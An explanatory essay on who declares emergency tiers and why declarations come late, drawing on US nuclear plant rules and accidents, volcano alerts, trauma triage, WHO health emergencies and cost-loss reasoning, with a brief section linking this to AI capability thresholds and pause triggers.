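# Who declares an emergency level, how fast, and why declarations come late

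## What it means to declare an emergency tier

Organisations that guard against disaster often sort emergencies into grades, or tiers. US nuclear plants have four: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Weather services and volcano observatories tend to use colours. Each tier has a set of responses and takes effect only when someone with the authority to do so formally announces it. This announcement is the declaration, which is separate from both noticing the danger and responding to it.

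Someone has to declare an emergency tier before the response to it begins, even if a gauge already reads high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees US reactors, and its *Emergency Classification* lists what each tier triggers. In a site area emergency, staff fill the emergency response centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people who would run an evacuation report to their duty stations. A general emergency starts protective actions that planners chose in advance for the public.

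### From signal to stand-down

In 2021, the emergency at La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of St Vincent, went through the whole sequence from signal to stand-down in four weeks. Lava had been oozing into the crater since December. *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* (Joseph, Camejo-Harry and colleagues, 2022) reports that the signal came around noon on 8 April (Universal Time), when seismometers picked up bursts of tremor about two and a half hours apart. Scientists at the University of the West Indies then assessed the chance that the eruption would turn explosive, a question they had been polling their experts on since January. The median answer had been about 10% for weeks and about 20% after a swarm of earthquakes in late March, and it now jumped to about 60%. The scientists alerted the authorities, and the declaration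 came at 18:00, when the alert level went to Red. The response was the evacuation of some 16,000 people. The first explosion came at 12:41 the next day, with no reported deaths or serious injuries. The stand-down came on 6 May, when the level was lowered to Orange as the earthquakes, gas and surface activity dwindled.

The declaration came quickly, six hours after the first tremor. But planners on the island estimated that a full evacuation would take 24 to 48 hours, and the declaration left less than 19. Waiting another 12 hours would have left less than seven.

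Declaring an emergency tier involves two jobs. The assessor judges whether the evidence meets the criteria, the written conditions for a tier. The declarer has the authority to put the tier into force. In St Vincent the scientists assessed the evidence and the authorities acted on their advice, but elsewhere one person does both jobs.

The sequence can fail at the declaration even when every earlier step has gone well. Imagine a town below an old earth dam. At two in the morning, the night operator sees muddy water seeping from the foot of the dam, a sign that the dam is eroding from the inside. The operator calls the duty engineer, who checks the criteria and correctly finds that the seepage meets the tier at which the town evacuates. Buses and drivers are available, but only the district manager can declare that tier. The manager remembers last year's evacuation, which proved unnecessary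 and brought a week of angry headlines, and asks for one more reading at dawn. The dam gives way at five, before anyone has ordered the evacuation.

Norwegian hospitals have national criteria for calling a trauma team, the group of specialists who meet a badly injured patient at the door. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* (Hønsi, Dehli and colleagues, 2026) examines records from one hospital, in Tromsø, for 2018 and 2023. Of 110 severely injured patients, 16 arrived without a trauma team to meet them. Ten of those 16 met at least one criterion for calling the team, but no one called it. Another four met only criteria that should have lowered the threshold for a call, and two met none, which is a gap in the criteria and not the fault of the staff. The numbers are small, and staff had the relevant information before the patient arrived in only half of the 16 cases.

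### The five choices in every rule

A rule for declaring emergencies has to specify who declares, on what criteria, within what time, what then follows automatically, and who may lower the tier again. If the rule omits any of these, they are decided by default, usually badly.

One person on shift may declare the level, as at a nuclear plant, or a senior official may do so after hearing from a committee of experts, as the head of the World Health Organization does. For volcanoes, the scientists themselves usually set the level. In US observatories the scientist in charge decides, generally by consensus of the staff, according to *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018). Rule-writers often neglect to specify who makes the declaration. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 35 hospitals and found that 28 used the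 national criteria word for word, but only 21 had written down who was allowed to call the trauma team, and 25 kept no record of who had called it.

Criteria can describe what has already happened or what is likely to happen. The NRC's general emergency covers events that have caused substantial damage to the reactor core "or shortly will cause" it, so the declarer must act on a forecast. The volcano alert levels of the United States and New Zealand, by contrast, follow the volcano's current activity.

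A time limit for declaring an emergency needs a defined starting point. US nuclear plants have fifteen minutes from when the control room has the indications that a criterion is met. If the rule for the invented dam had allowed thirty minutes from the engineer's report, the limit would have expired long before dawn. If the thirty minutes started only when the manager felt sure, they would never have started, and the manager would not have broken the rule by waiting.

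Experts disagree about what a declaration should trigger automatically. Fearnley and Beaven note that the American and New Zealand levels carry no instructions for the public. The Japanese levels specify the extent of evacuation, and on Montserrat the level assigned to a zone determines who may enter it. Some volcanologists object to such links because they expose scientists to social and political pressure. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* counters that Indonesia has linked levels to action for decades and has saved many tens of thousands of lives by doing so. These claims can both be true, because automatic consequences make a declaration useful but also give anyone they would harm a reason to pressure whoever declares the level. Removing the link does not remove the pressure. Fearnley's earlier research on the US observatories found that scientists still took social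 and political factors into account when they chose a level, even though the levels there do not order anyone to do anything.

Authorities can also go beyond the actions linked to a tier. In Ravenna, in northern Italy, they ordered evacuations at yellow alert, although the city's plan reserves that step for a later stage. *Local responses to the threats of dramatic crises* reports that they accepted that people would criticise them if the evacuations proved unnecessary.

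The power to lower a tier gets the least attention, but it affects how all the other powers are used, because an official who can't see how a tier will end has a reason not to declare it. Lowering a tier too early puts people back in danger, but Joseph and colleagues point out that people also stop complying with evacuations that drag on, as they did on St Vincent and at other volcanoes. The Red level on St Vincent lasted two weeks beyond the final explosion.

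### Two errors and a test

Under-declaration means declaring too low a tier, declaring too late, or not declaring at all when the criteria are met. Over-declaration means declaring a tier that the criteria or later evidence do not support. A declaration that later evidence does not support may still have been right when it was made. If La Soufrière had gone quiet on 9 April, the Red alert would have counted as an over-declaration in hindsight, but the 60% chance of explosion would still have justified it.

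Hoås and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons advises hospitals to miss no more than 5% of severely injured patients, but tolerates up to 35% of trauma team calls being for patients who turn out not to be severely injured. Tromsø exceeded both limits, failing to call the team for 15% of its severely injured patients and making 81% of its calls for people with lesser injuries. An organisation can therefore raise the alarm far too often and still fail to raise it for the people who need it.

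Declaring an emergency tier is worthwhile when p × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that declaring would avoid, and C is the cost of declaring. Equivalently, p must exceed C/L, which forecasters call the cost-loss ratio.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a loss of 1,000 units, a timely declaration would prevent all of it, and declaring causes a loss of 20 units. Declaring prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, so society gains by declaring, as it would at any probability above 2%. If the same situation arises twenty times, the larger loss will threaten about once, and the other nineteen declarations will look foolish afterwards. Declaring every time is still worthwhile, because twenty declarations cause a loss of 400 units and prevent a loss of about 1,000. A precautionary declaration is one made because nobody can rule out a tier, before anyone has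 shown that things have reached it. Such declarations often pass this test.

In the same case, the declarer might personally bear 15 of the 20 units of harm from declaring, as blame, lost standing and a bad year at work, but only a tenth of the loss from not declaring, or 100 units. At a 5% probability, the declarer's expected loss from not declaring would be 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is less than 15, so the declarer would hold back until the probability passed 15%. Between 2% and 15%, the declarer would be better off not declaring even though the public needs a declaration.

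The imbalance can also make the declarer act too readily. If the declarer bears half of the loss but only 2 units of the cost, declaring is in its interest once the probability exceeds 0.4%. It would therefore declare at a 1% chance, even though society would bear a cost of 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 10.

| Whose costs and losses | Loss avoided | Cost of declaring | Declares when the probability exceeds |
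|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Declarer who pays mostly for false alarms | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Declarer who pays mostly for misses | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

*On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) works through a fuller version with rainfall forecasts for the English county of Devon and four warning tiers, from green to red. It uses two hypothetical tables of losses, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster worried about embarrassment. A red warning followed by very little rain was a loss of 25 points for the public and 70 for the forecaster. With identical forecasts, the public's table led to a red warning in the three highest of eight forecast categories, while the forecaster's table never led to a warning above amber. Amber was enough to protect the forecaster, because heavy rain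 after an amber warning was a loss of only 10 points, compared with 100 after a green one. When a scale has several tiers, a nervous declarer can usually declare one tier too low instead of choosing between alarm and silence.

The test treats each declaration as a separate event, but people who have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled users with limited patience for false alarms and found that the best threshold for warning them can lie above the cost-loss ratio. Some reluctance to declare is therefore in the public's interest, and a declarer who waits for a probability above 2% is not necessarily putting reputation first. The right amount of reluctance depends on how quickly people lose patience with false alarms.

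A declarer doesn't have to be dishonest for any of this to happen. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five awkward accounting cases. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that they worked for an outside investor. In further experiments, people who had argued for one side were then offered money for accurate private estimates, but these leaned the same way as their public ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased judgments. The gap among the auditors is modest, and approving accounts is different from declaring an emergency, but the dam manager may well have sincerely thought that night that one reading was not enough, without any fear of headlines.

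Others protect themselves knowingly. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had been partly self-protective, and 80% reported at least one. Self-protection can also lead to unnecessary action. The same article cites a survey in which 93% of US doctors practised some defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that the patient did not need. A doctor can be sued over a missed diagnosis but rarely pays for the scan, and the same imbalance produces over-declaration.

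### Why the question now arises for AI

Developers and governments are writing rules of this kind for artificial intelligence, and some would slow or stop work. The rules rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI has "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on a model's further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Features for a Centralised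 AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project set its thresholds for reporting a capability well below those for a pause, which would give decision-makers some warning, though somebody would still have to declare the pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to pause development "when necessary" for lacking both a precise trigger and a process, and without those nobody can tell when a declaration is due or who should make it.

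## Declaration by one person on shift at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants specify in writing what triggers an emergency declaration and who makes it. That person is the shift manager, the senior licensed operator in charge of the plant at that hour, who becomes the emergency director when something goes wrong. The shift manager works from a table of criteria, has fifteen minutes to make the declaration, and doesn't need agreement from anyone, including company headquarters and officials in Washington.

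### What the four tiers set off

The industry's standard guide to the criteria is *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), usually called NEI 99-01. It was published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, and the NRC has endorsed it. The guide defines each tier by how far the plant's safety has declined and how much radiation could reach people outside. It compares that radiation with the protective action guide, the dose at which the US Environmental Protection Agency advises officials to consider evacuating people or keeping them indoors. In the early days of an accident, that dose is 1 to 5 rem over four days. By comparison, an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year.

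| Tier | State of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may be slipping, but no release that needs an outside response | Operators come to readiness and tell the authorities |
| Alert | Actual or possible substantial loss of safety; any release is a small fraction of the guide dose | Emergency staff stand ready, check radiation if necessary and keep the authorities informed |
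| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public; doses beyond the site boundary stay below the guide | Emergency centres fill, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff go to their posts |
| General emergency | Actual or imminent core damage, with possible loss of containment; doses may exceed the guide well beyond the site | Authorities start protective actions for the public |

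An attack can put a plant in any of these tiers without releasing radiation. If attackers take physical control of the plant, that alone is a general emergency.

Declaring an unusual event, the lowest level, commits the company to some telephone calls and a good deal of paperwork, and nobody outside the plant has to leave home. C in the cost test is therefore small, so even a modest chance that things will get worse justifies declaring. Both C and the evidence that the criteria require rise steeply at the top of the scale.

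### From the alarm to the telephone call

If a pipe carrying reactor coolant starts to leak, pressure falls in the reactor and rises in the containment, the sealed building around it. The operators compare instruments to confirm the readings, and the shift manager turns to the table of emergency action levels, which many control rooms display as a wallboard. Each action level is a reading, an event or an observation that places the plant in a tier.

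The legal basis for the table is *Appendix E to Part 50*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires plants to base the levels on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as on radiation monitors, and gives containment pressure and the response of the emergency cooling system as examples. The company must agree on the first set of levels with state and local authorities, get the NRC's approval, and review the levels with those authorities every year. Debate over where to set a threshold therefore takes place in meetings, well before an emergency.

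The guide classifies the most serious accidents by the state of three barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system, and the containment. The loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an alert. The loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a site area emergency. A general emergency requires the loss of two barriers and at least the potential loss of the third. The leaking pipe is an alert at first. It becomes a site area emergency if the fuel then overheats and its cladding fails, and a general emergency if pressure also threatens the containment. The shift manager only has to count the barriers that have failed or are about to fail, without predicting how the accident will end. When several criteria are met at once, the highest level applies.

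The shift manager then announces the tier and the time, and a colleague fills in a notification form for the manager to approve. The plant calls the state and local authorities first, and then the NRC's operations centre over a dedicated line, or by ordinary telephone if that line is not working.

Federal planning criteria bar the person in charge from delegating the decisions to notify outside authorities and to recommend protective actions to them. Plants' own emergency plans commonly bar delegating the choice of emergency level as well. Other people can read the instruments, look up the criteria and make the phone calls, but the same person assesses the emergency and declares it. A subordinate who has identified the right level therefore still has to persuade the shift manager to declare it.

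The authority to declare an emergency passes from the person on shift to a more senior manager only after a formal handover. Off-duty staff typically take an hour or more to arrive and open the emergency centres. The relieving director hears a briefing and agrees on the moment of transfer with the person on shift, and the staff are told who is now in charge. An executive who arrives before the handover has no power to declare an emergency or forbid a declaration.

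Until relief arrives, the shift manager must also run a damaged plant. NRC rules used to require "adequate" staffing on each shift without defining the term, as the NRC acknowledged in *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2011). Since 2011, plants have had to show by detailed analysis that nobody on shift has other duties that would delay their emergency tasks.

The table can't cover everything, so each tier has a criterion for other conditions that the emergency director judges to warrant it. When an earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia at 13:51 on 23 August 2011, both reactors shut down and the site lost its outside power. The shift manager declared an alert on judgment at 14:03, without waiting for anyone to work out how hard the ground had shaken. Under the guide, the director may also declare a tier as soon as reaching its threshold looks imminent. The director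 may not use this discretion to withhold a declaration when a specific criterion applies.

Applying the rest of the table also takes more than reading instruments. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft of its next revision requires the shift manager to consider all information that bears on a criterion, including the notes and the explanation of the criterion's purpose.

### The fifteen-minute limit

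Appendix E requires a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency "within 15 minutes after the availability of indications to plant operators" that it has passed an emergency action level. The 15 minutes start when the indications are available, even if nobody has noticed or believed them yet, so an operator who overlooks an alarm for ten minutes has five left. Time spent checking whether a reading is genuine also counts. If a criterion depends on a laboratory sample or a dose calculation, the 15 minutes start when the result reaches the operators.

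The fifteen minutes are a maximum. Once the shift manager has identified the tier, the plant must declare it as soon as possible, so a manager who identifies it after four minutes can't wait until the fourteenth to announce it. The rule also forbids treating the limit as a "grace period to attempt to restore plant conditions to avoid declaring". Without that ban, a crew that thought it could restart a failed pump in twelve minutes would have a reason to try that first. A failed attempt would delay the warning to people outside by twelve minutes, and after a successful one they would never learn how close the plant had come to a worse accident.

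The plant may delay the declaration only for urgent safety actions, and only if the delay does not deny state and local authorities the chance to protect the public. For example, the operators may shut a valve first, but not if the authorities need that time to start an evacuation.

The plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within fifteen minutes of declaring an emergency. It must notify the NRC immediately after that, and no later than an hour after the declaration. *10 C.F.R. § 53.1630* repeats the one-hour limit for plants licensed under the newer Part 53. Sirens and other public alerts have a design goal of about fifteen minutes from the decision to use them. A plant that used all the time allowed would therefore declare at minute 15 and notify the authorities at minute 30. The public would be alerted at about minute 45, plus however long the authorities took to decide.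 The longer limit for notifying the NRC makes sense because the NRC does not carry out evacuations.

#### A fire alarm in minutes

Some criteria include a delay. A single fire alarm often comes from a faulty detector, so NEI 99-01 gives the crew thirty minutes to check whether there is a fire. If the crew still doesn't know by then, and the alarm is in a room on the plant's list of important areas, the plant must declare an unusual event.

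| Time | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | One detector sounds in a listed room, with no other sign of fire; an operator goes to look | Thirty minutes to verify |
| 02:20 | The operator reports that the door will not open | Ten minutes left |
| 02:30 | Nobody has shown whether there is a fire | The plant meets the criterion |
| 02:31 | The shift manager declares an unusual event | At the first opportunity |
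| 02:46 | Latest time to notify state and local authorities | Fifteen minutes from declaration |
| 03:31 | Latest time to notify the NRC | One hour from declaration |

The shift manager should declare at 02:30, when the built-in thirty-minute delay ends. The NRC's staff guidance doesn't allow another fifteen minutes, until 02:45, because the crew can do its assessment during the delay and has nothing left to assess when it ends. If the shift manager is on the telephone to the fire brigade at 02:30, the declaration should come immediately after the call.

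For a confirmed fire, a different criterion gives the crew fifteen minutes from the report to put it out. If the operator forces the door at 02:28 and sees flames, the criterion is not met until 02:43, thirteen minutes later than if the door had stayed shut. A shift manager who followed the table strictly would therefore declare later for a known fire than for an unexplained alarm. A sensible shift manager avoids this by declaring as soon as it is clear that the brigade will not put the fire out in time, which the guidance allows.

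#### How the limit became binding

Since the 1990s, NRC staff had treated fifteen minutes as a reasonable goal for declaring an emergency, but only in guidance, which plants do not have to follow. The binding rules required notice within fifteen minutes of a declaration but set no time limit for making one. A plant could take an hour to declare an emergency, telephone the state fourteen minutes later, and still comply with the rules.

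The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) closed this gap by adding the limit to Appendix E. According to the NRC's *Summary of Public Comments Received on Proposed Revisions*, the agency received 94 submissions before settling the text and had asked whether research and test reactors should face a similar limit. The adopted limit covers only power reactors.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

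The limit was still in force, with the same wording, on 26 August 2026, but the rules around it are changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within eighteen months. In March 2026 the agency told a public meeting that it was on target to meet the 23 November deadline, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026).

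On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed its largest rewrite of reactor licensing in decades. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026) would remove "prescriptive language of lesser safety significance" from the emergency planning rules. Its summary does not list the fifteen-minute limit among the removals. However, the proposal would open performance-based emergency planning to every type of reactor. Only small modular reactors and other newer designs can use that option now, and plants that do so follow a separate set of requirements instead of Appendix E. If large plants could switch, the fixed limit might no longer apply to some of them, even with its wording unchanged.

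The NRC has also agreed to consider, in later rulemaking, the fifteen-minute practice for notifying the authorities. It said so in a July 2025 Federal Register notice about a petition on protective actions in a general emergency. These actions can themselves injure and kill people, and evacuating hospitals in a hurry is dangerous, so the objection behind the petition merits consideration. But it concerns what officials do after a warning, and is a weak reason to warn them later.

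### What the drill scores measure

The NRC's main regular evidence on declarations is an indicator called drill and exercise performance. It is the share of occasions, over the past eight quarters, on which a plant's staff chose a tier, notified the authorities or recommended protective actions both accurately and on time. A plant is rated green at 90% or above, white below 90% and yellow below 70%. A white rating brings extra inspection. Industry scores have generally been in the mid-nineties, so staff who practise with the table nearly always use it correctly and quickly.

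The indicator pools three tasks, so a good score on the easier ones can hide trouble with declarations. Suppose a hypothetical plant gets 15 of 100 tier choices wrong, but only 2 of 140 notifications and recommendations. Its overall score is 223 out of 240, or 93%, which is rated green even though it chose the right tier only 85% of the time.

Real emergencies also count towards the indicator, but they are so rare that they barely affect it. If the same plant missed its only real declaration in two years, its score would fall by less than half a percentage point.

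A drill also removes most of the reasons for declaring late. The crew know that an emergency is coming. The scenario's writer chose readings that match a row in the table, and an evaluator knows which row. The crew are graded on declaring, and they face no questions from reporters afterwards. On an ordinary night, the most likely explanation for an odd reading is a bad instrument, and a shift manager who declares will have to explain the decision to the company in the morning. Drills therefore test whether people can apply the criteria, but they provide little evidence of whether people will think to check the table in the first place.

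On 6 August 2005, operators at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey failed to declare an emergency after sea grass clogged the water intake. The water level there fell past the threshold for an unusual event and then past the one for an alert. The operators were busy keeping the plant running and did not check the level against the table of emergency thresholds. Because they declared neither tier, the state and the county had no chance to start their own first steps. NRC inspectors rated the lapse white, meaning of low to moderate safety significance. The evidence and the criteria were clear, and a drill on reading the table would not have helped because the crew did not consult it.

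Some declarations have also been quick under pressure. At Nine Mile Point in New York, at 05:48 on 13 August 1991, an electrical fault knocked out the control room's alarm panels as the reactor shut down. The shift supervisor declared a site area emergency at 06:00. At Vogtle in Georgia, at 09:20 on 20 March 1990, a truck hit a support for a power line, and one reactor, shut down for refuelling, lost all power to its safety equipment. The criterion required the loss to last more than fifteen minutes, and the declaration came at 09:40, five minutes after that limit had passed. The accident had also cut power to the main network for calling state and county officials, and some of them learned of the emergency well after they should have.

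These cases are too few to show how often declarations come late. Nobody knows how many times a plant has briefly passed a threshold without anyone noticing, because such events are counted only if someone finds them later. When a plant discovers one after the danger has passed, NEI 99-01 calls for a report to the NRC but no declaration, because no emergency response is needed by then.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

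The worst accident at a US commercial reactor began at about 04:00 on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant poured out. The operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel had gone off, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut.

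Emergency cooling started automatically about two minutes into the accident. A reading on another instrument made it seem that the system held too much water, so the operators reduced the flow. More than a hundred alarms were sounding. At 06:22 someone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which stopped the water loss. By then the top of the core had been out of water for some time and the fuel was failing.

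The plant declared a site emergency, the equivalent tier in its own plan, at 06:56, nearly three hours after the accident began. Radiation alarms had already gone off around the plant. The plant called the state's emergency agency at 07:02. By then the station manager had arrived and taken charge, and at 07:24 the manager declared a general emergency. When the plant called the NRC's regional office, it reached an answering service, and it did not get through to the staff until shortly before 08:00.

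Once the radiation readings arrived, the declarations and the call to the state took less than half an hour. The delay came in the three hours before that, when the operators misunderstood the plant's condition. All the evidence of a leak was in the control room, including high temperatures in the pipe beyond the stuck valve and rising pressure in the containment. The operators were experienced, but they explained it away. A fifteen-minute limit would have helped only if the criteria had required them to classify the symptoms before agreeing on the cause.

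The NRC rewrote its emergency planning rules in 1980, partly in response to the accident, and current criteria come much closer to doing this. Under the barrier count, a serious loss of coolant is a reason to declare, whatever the crew believe about the valve. An automatic start of emergency cooling would now lead a shift manager to check the table within minutes.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Japanese law divided the job of declaring an emergency among three parties. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to report specified events, the minister in charge of nuclear safety had to check the report and draft a declaration, and the prime minister had to issue it.

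An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant about fifty minutes later. By 15:42, within minutes of losing all mains and emergency generator power, the site superintendent had reported the loss. The flood had also disabled the batteries that ran the instruments for the first two reactors, and operators were using torches to read any gauges that still worked. At 16:36 the superintendent judged that those two reactors met the legal condition for a nuclear emergency, because nobody could confirm that water was still reaching their cores. TEPCO reported this at 16:45. It briefly withdrew the report for the first reactor when a water gauge came back, then renewed it at 17:07 when the gauge failed again.

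The minister reached the prime minister's office with the request at about 17:42. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked about the state of the reactors and the legal grounds, then left at 18:12 for a meeting with the leaders of other parties. The declaration came at 19:03, two hours and eighteen minutes after TEPCO's report. TEPCO later estimated that core damage in the first reactor began at about 18:50.

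| 11 March 2011 | Event | Time since the 16:45 report |
|---|---|---|
| 15:42 | Superintendent reports the loss of power | |
| 16:45 | TEPCO reports a nuclear emergency | 0 min |
| 17:42 | Minister asks the prime minister to declare | 57 min |
| 19:03 | Prime minister declares | 2 h 18 min |
| 20:50 | Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km | 4 h 5 min |
| 21:23 | Prime minister orders evacuation within 3 km | 4 h 38 min |

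The delay held up the government's nuclear emergency headquarters, which could not legally exist until the declaration, but it did not decide the fate of the reactors, whose crews kept working throughout. Fukushima's prefectural government eventually ordered the first evacuation without waiting for Tokyo. It would be unfair to blame the whole delay on the choice of declarer, since a tsunami had killed thousands of people that afternoon and much of the telephone network was down. Still, the law set the prime minister no time limit, and the interruption for a party meeting shows how a head of government's other commitments can delay the decision.

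### Whether instruments explain the speed

Shift managers may declare quickly because their criteria are instrument readings and the plant's own staff see those readings first. Fukushima supports only the second reason. The superintendent reported the power loss within minutes, while people further away needed explanations of what those on site already knew. A US plant would have lost about as much time if a governor had to declare the emergency.

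But Three Mile Island had both the readings and the people, and the declaration still took three hours. At Nine Mile Point and Fukushima, people acted while their instruments were failing. Both had a criterion that made missing information a reason to act. The crew at Nine Mile Point could declare without knowing what had gone wrong behind the dead panels, because losing the panels during a shutdown was itself a criterion in the table. NEI 99-01's rule for an unverified fire alarm works the same way. Such criteria matter more than good instruments, because a bad accident tends to damage the instruments too.

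The shift manager's employer also has a clear interest in avoiding an emergency declaration. Several safeguards counter that interest: outsiders have agreed to the thresholds, logs record when each indication appeared, and inspectors can compare those times with the time of the declaration. These safeguards don't always work, as Oyster Creek showed.

The shift manager also has less to decide than the title of emergency director suggests, because state or local officials order evacuations. Appendix E requires each plan to identify those officials. The shift manager declares the emergency and makes recommendations, and the officials weigh the harm of moving people against the harm of leaving them where they are. A shift manager can therefore declare a general emergency without deciding whether to evacuate a nursing home ten miles away at night. Kan's office had to deal with both the declaration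 and the evacuation.

This arrangement works for hazards whose signs appear in one building within minutes and that engineers understand well enough to write the table in advance. A shift manager with a table could not have done the scientists' work at La Soufrière.

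## Declaration by an official advised by experts in international health emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares international health emergencies, relying largely on reports from the governments of affected countries. The Director-General applies a general definition rather than fixed thresholds for instrument readings, normally consults a committee of experts first, and has no deadline for deciding.

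The legal name for such an emergency is a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. It comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds 196 states and took its present form in 2005. An event is a PHEIC if it meets three conditions:

- It is extraordinary.
- It poses a health risk to other states through international spread.
- It may need a coordinated international response.

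Because the definition covers risks and possible needs, the Director-General can declare before a disease has crossed any border.

### From a first report to a declaration

The state where an outbreak begins makes the first assessment. Its designated reporting office uses a short questionnaire, Annex 2 of the regulations (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012, *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*). The four questions are whether the event seriously affects public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread abroad, and could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

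On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where four health workers had died within four days. Deaths like these are serious and unusual, so they would require notification even before a laboratory had identified the disease.

The 24-hour limit starts only when the state has finished its assessment, so it doesn't apply to an outbreak that nobody has noticed or that local officials have hidden. WHO can also ask a state to verify press reports and other unofficial information, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received an answer on 3 January.

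If the event looks serious enough, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts chosen for that event. The committee for COVID-19 had 15 members, according to one of them (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). The committee assesses the event and advises the Director-General, who decides whether to declare an emergency and may reject the advice.

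The regulations set no deadline for convening the committee, for its advice, or for the Director-General's decision. The only time limit at this stage is 48 hours for the affected state to agree with the Director-General that a PHEIC exists. If the state has not agreed by then, the question goes to the committee.

The procedure can still be quick. The first committee met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

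A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, WHO's advice to states on matters such as screening travellers. States don't have to follow them, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A declaration doesn't release a fixed sum of money or send anyone to the scene, and governments have no standing orders to carry out, as a nuclear plant's staff do. Most of a PHEIC's benefit and harm depends on how some 200 governments choose to react.

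### Days from first report to declaration

The table counts from the first report to WHO, or from WHO's own first public notice where that is the clearer date.

| Emergency | Starting event | Declared | Days | Committee meetings by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | US reports cases, 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | 1 |
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO publishes Guinea's notification, 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1 |
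| Zika | Regional alert on neurological disorders, 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 | 1 |
| Ebola, DRC | Government declares outbreak, 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of Wuhan cluster, 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 2 |
| Mpox, 2022 | UK reports a case, 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 2 |
| Mpox, 2024 | WHO notice on new pattern of spread in DRC, 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | 1 |
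| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | Alert from Mongbwalu, 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | 0 |

One of WHO's PHEICs, for polio, does not fit the table. The disease had been circulating for decades when its spread threatened the campaign to eradicate it. WHO declared the emergency in May 2014, and the declaration was still in force more than ten years later.

Five of the eight declarations took two months or more, though the figures depend on which starting event is used. The 2024 mpox declaration took 265 days counted from WHO's first notice, but only about three weeks counted from late July, when the DRC's eastern neighbours began to report cases of a new strain. Setting a time limit would require choosing between such starting points, and the regulations do not specify one.

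The committee for West African Ebola met only once before the declaration, on 6 and 7 August 2014, so its deliberations account for two of the 138 days. The rest of the delay came before it met. By then, WHO had counted almost 1,800 cases and more than 900 deaths.

In the DRC, by contrast, WHO convened the committee early and often, but the committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting the disease had reached Uganda. About 1,700 people had died by the time the committee changed its advice in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border.

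The COVID-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020, and its vote ended in a tie, the first known, according to Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020). It met again the next day, was still split almost evenly, and concluded that it was too early to declare a PHEIC. The members had asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from 581 on 23 January to 7,818 on 30 January, when the committee reconvened and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC.

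It is hard to tell how much difference that week's delay made. An international panel led by two former heads of government concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, but also that most countries did little during February, after the declaration. Declaring a week earlier might not have led them to act any sooner.

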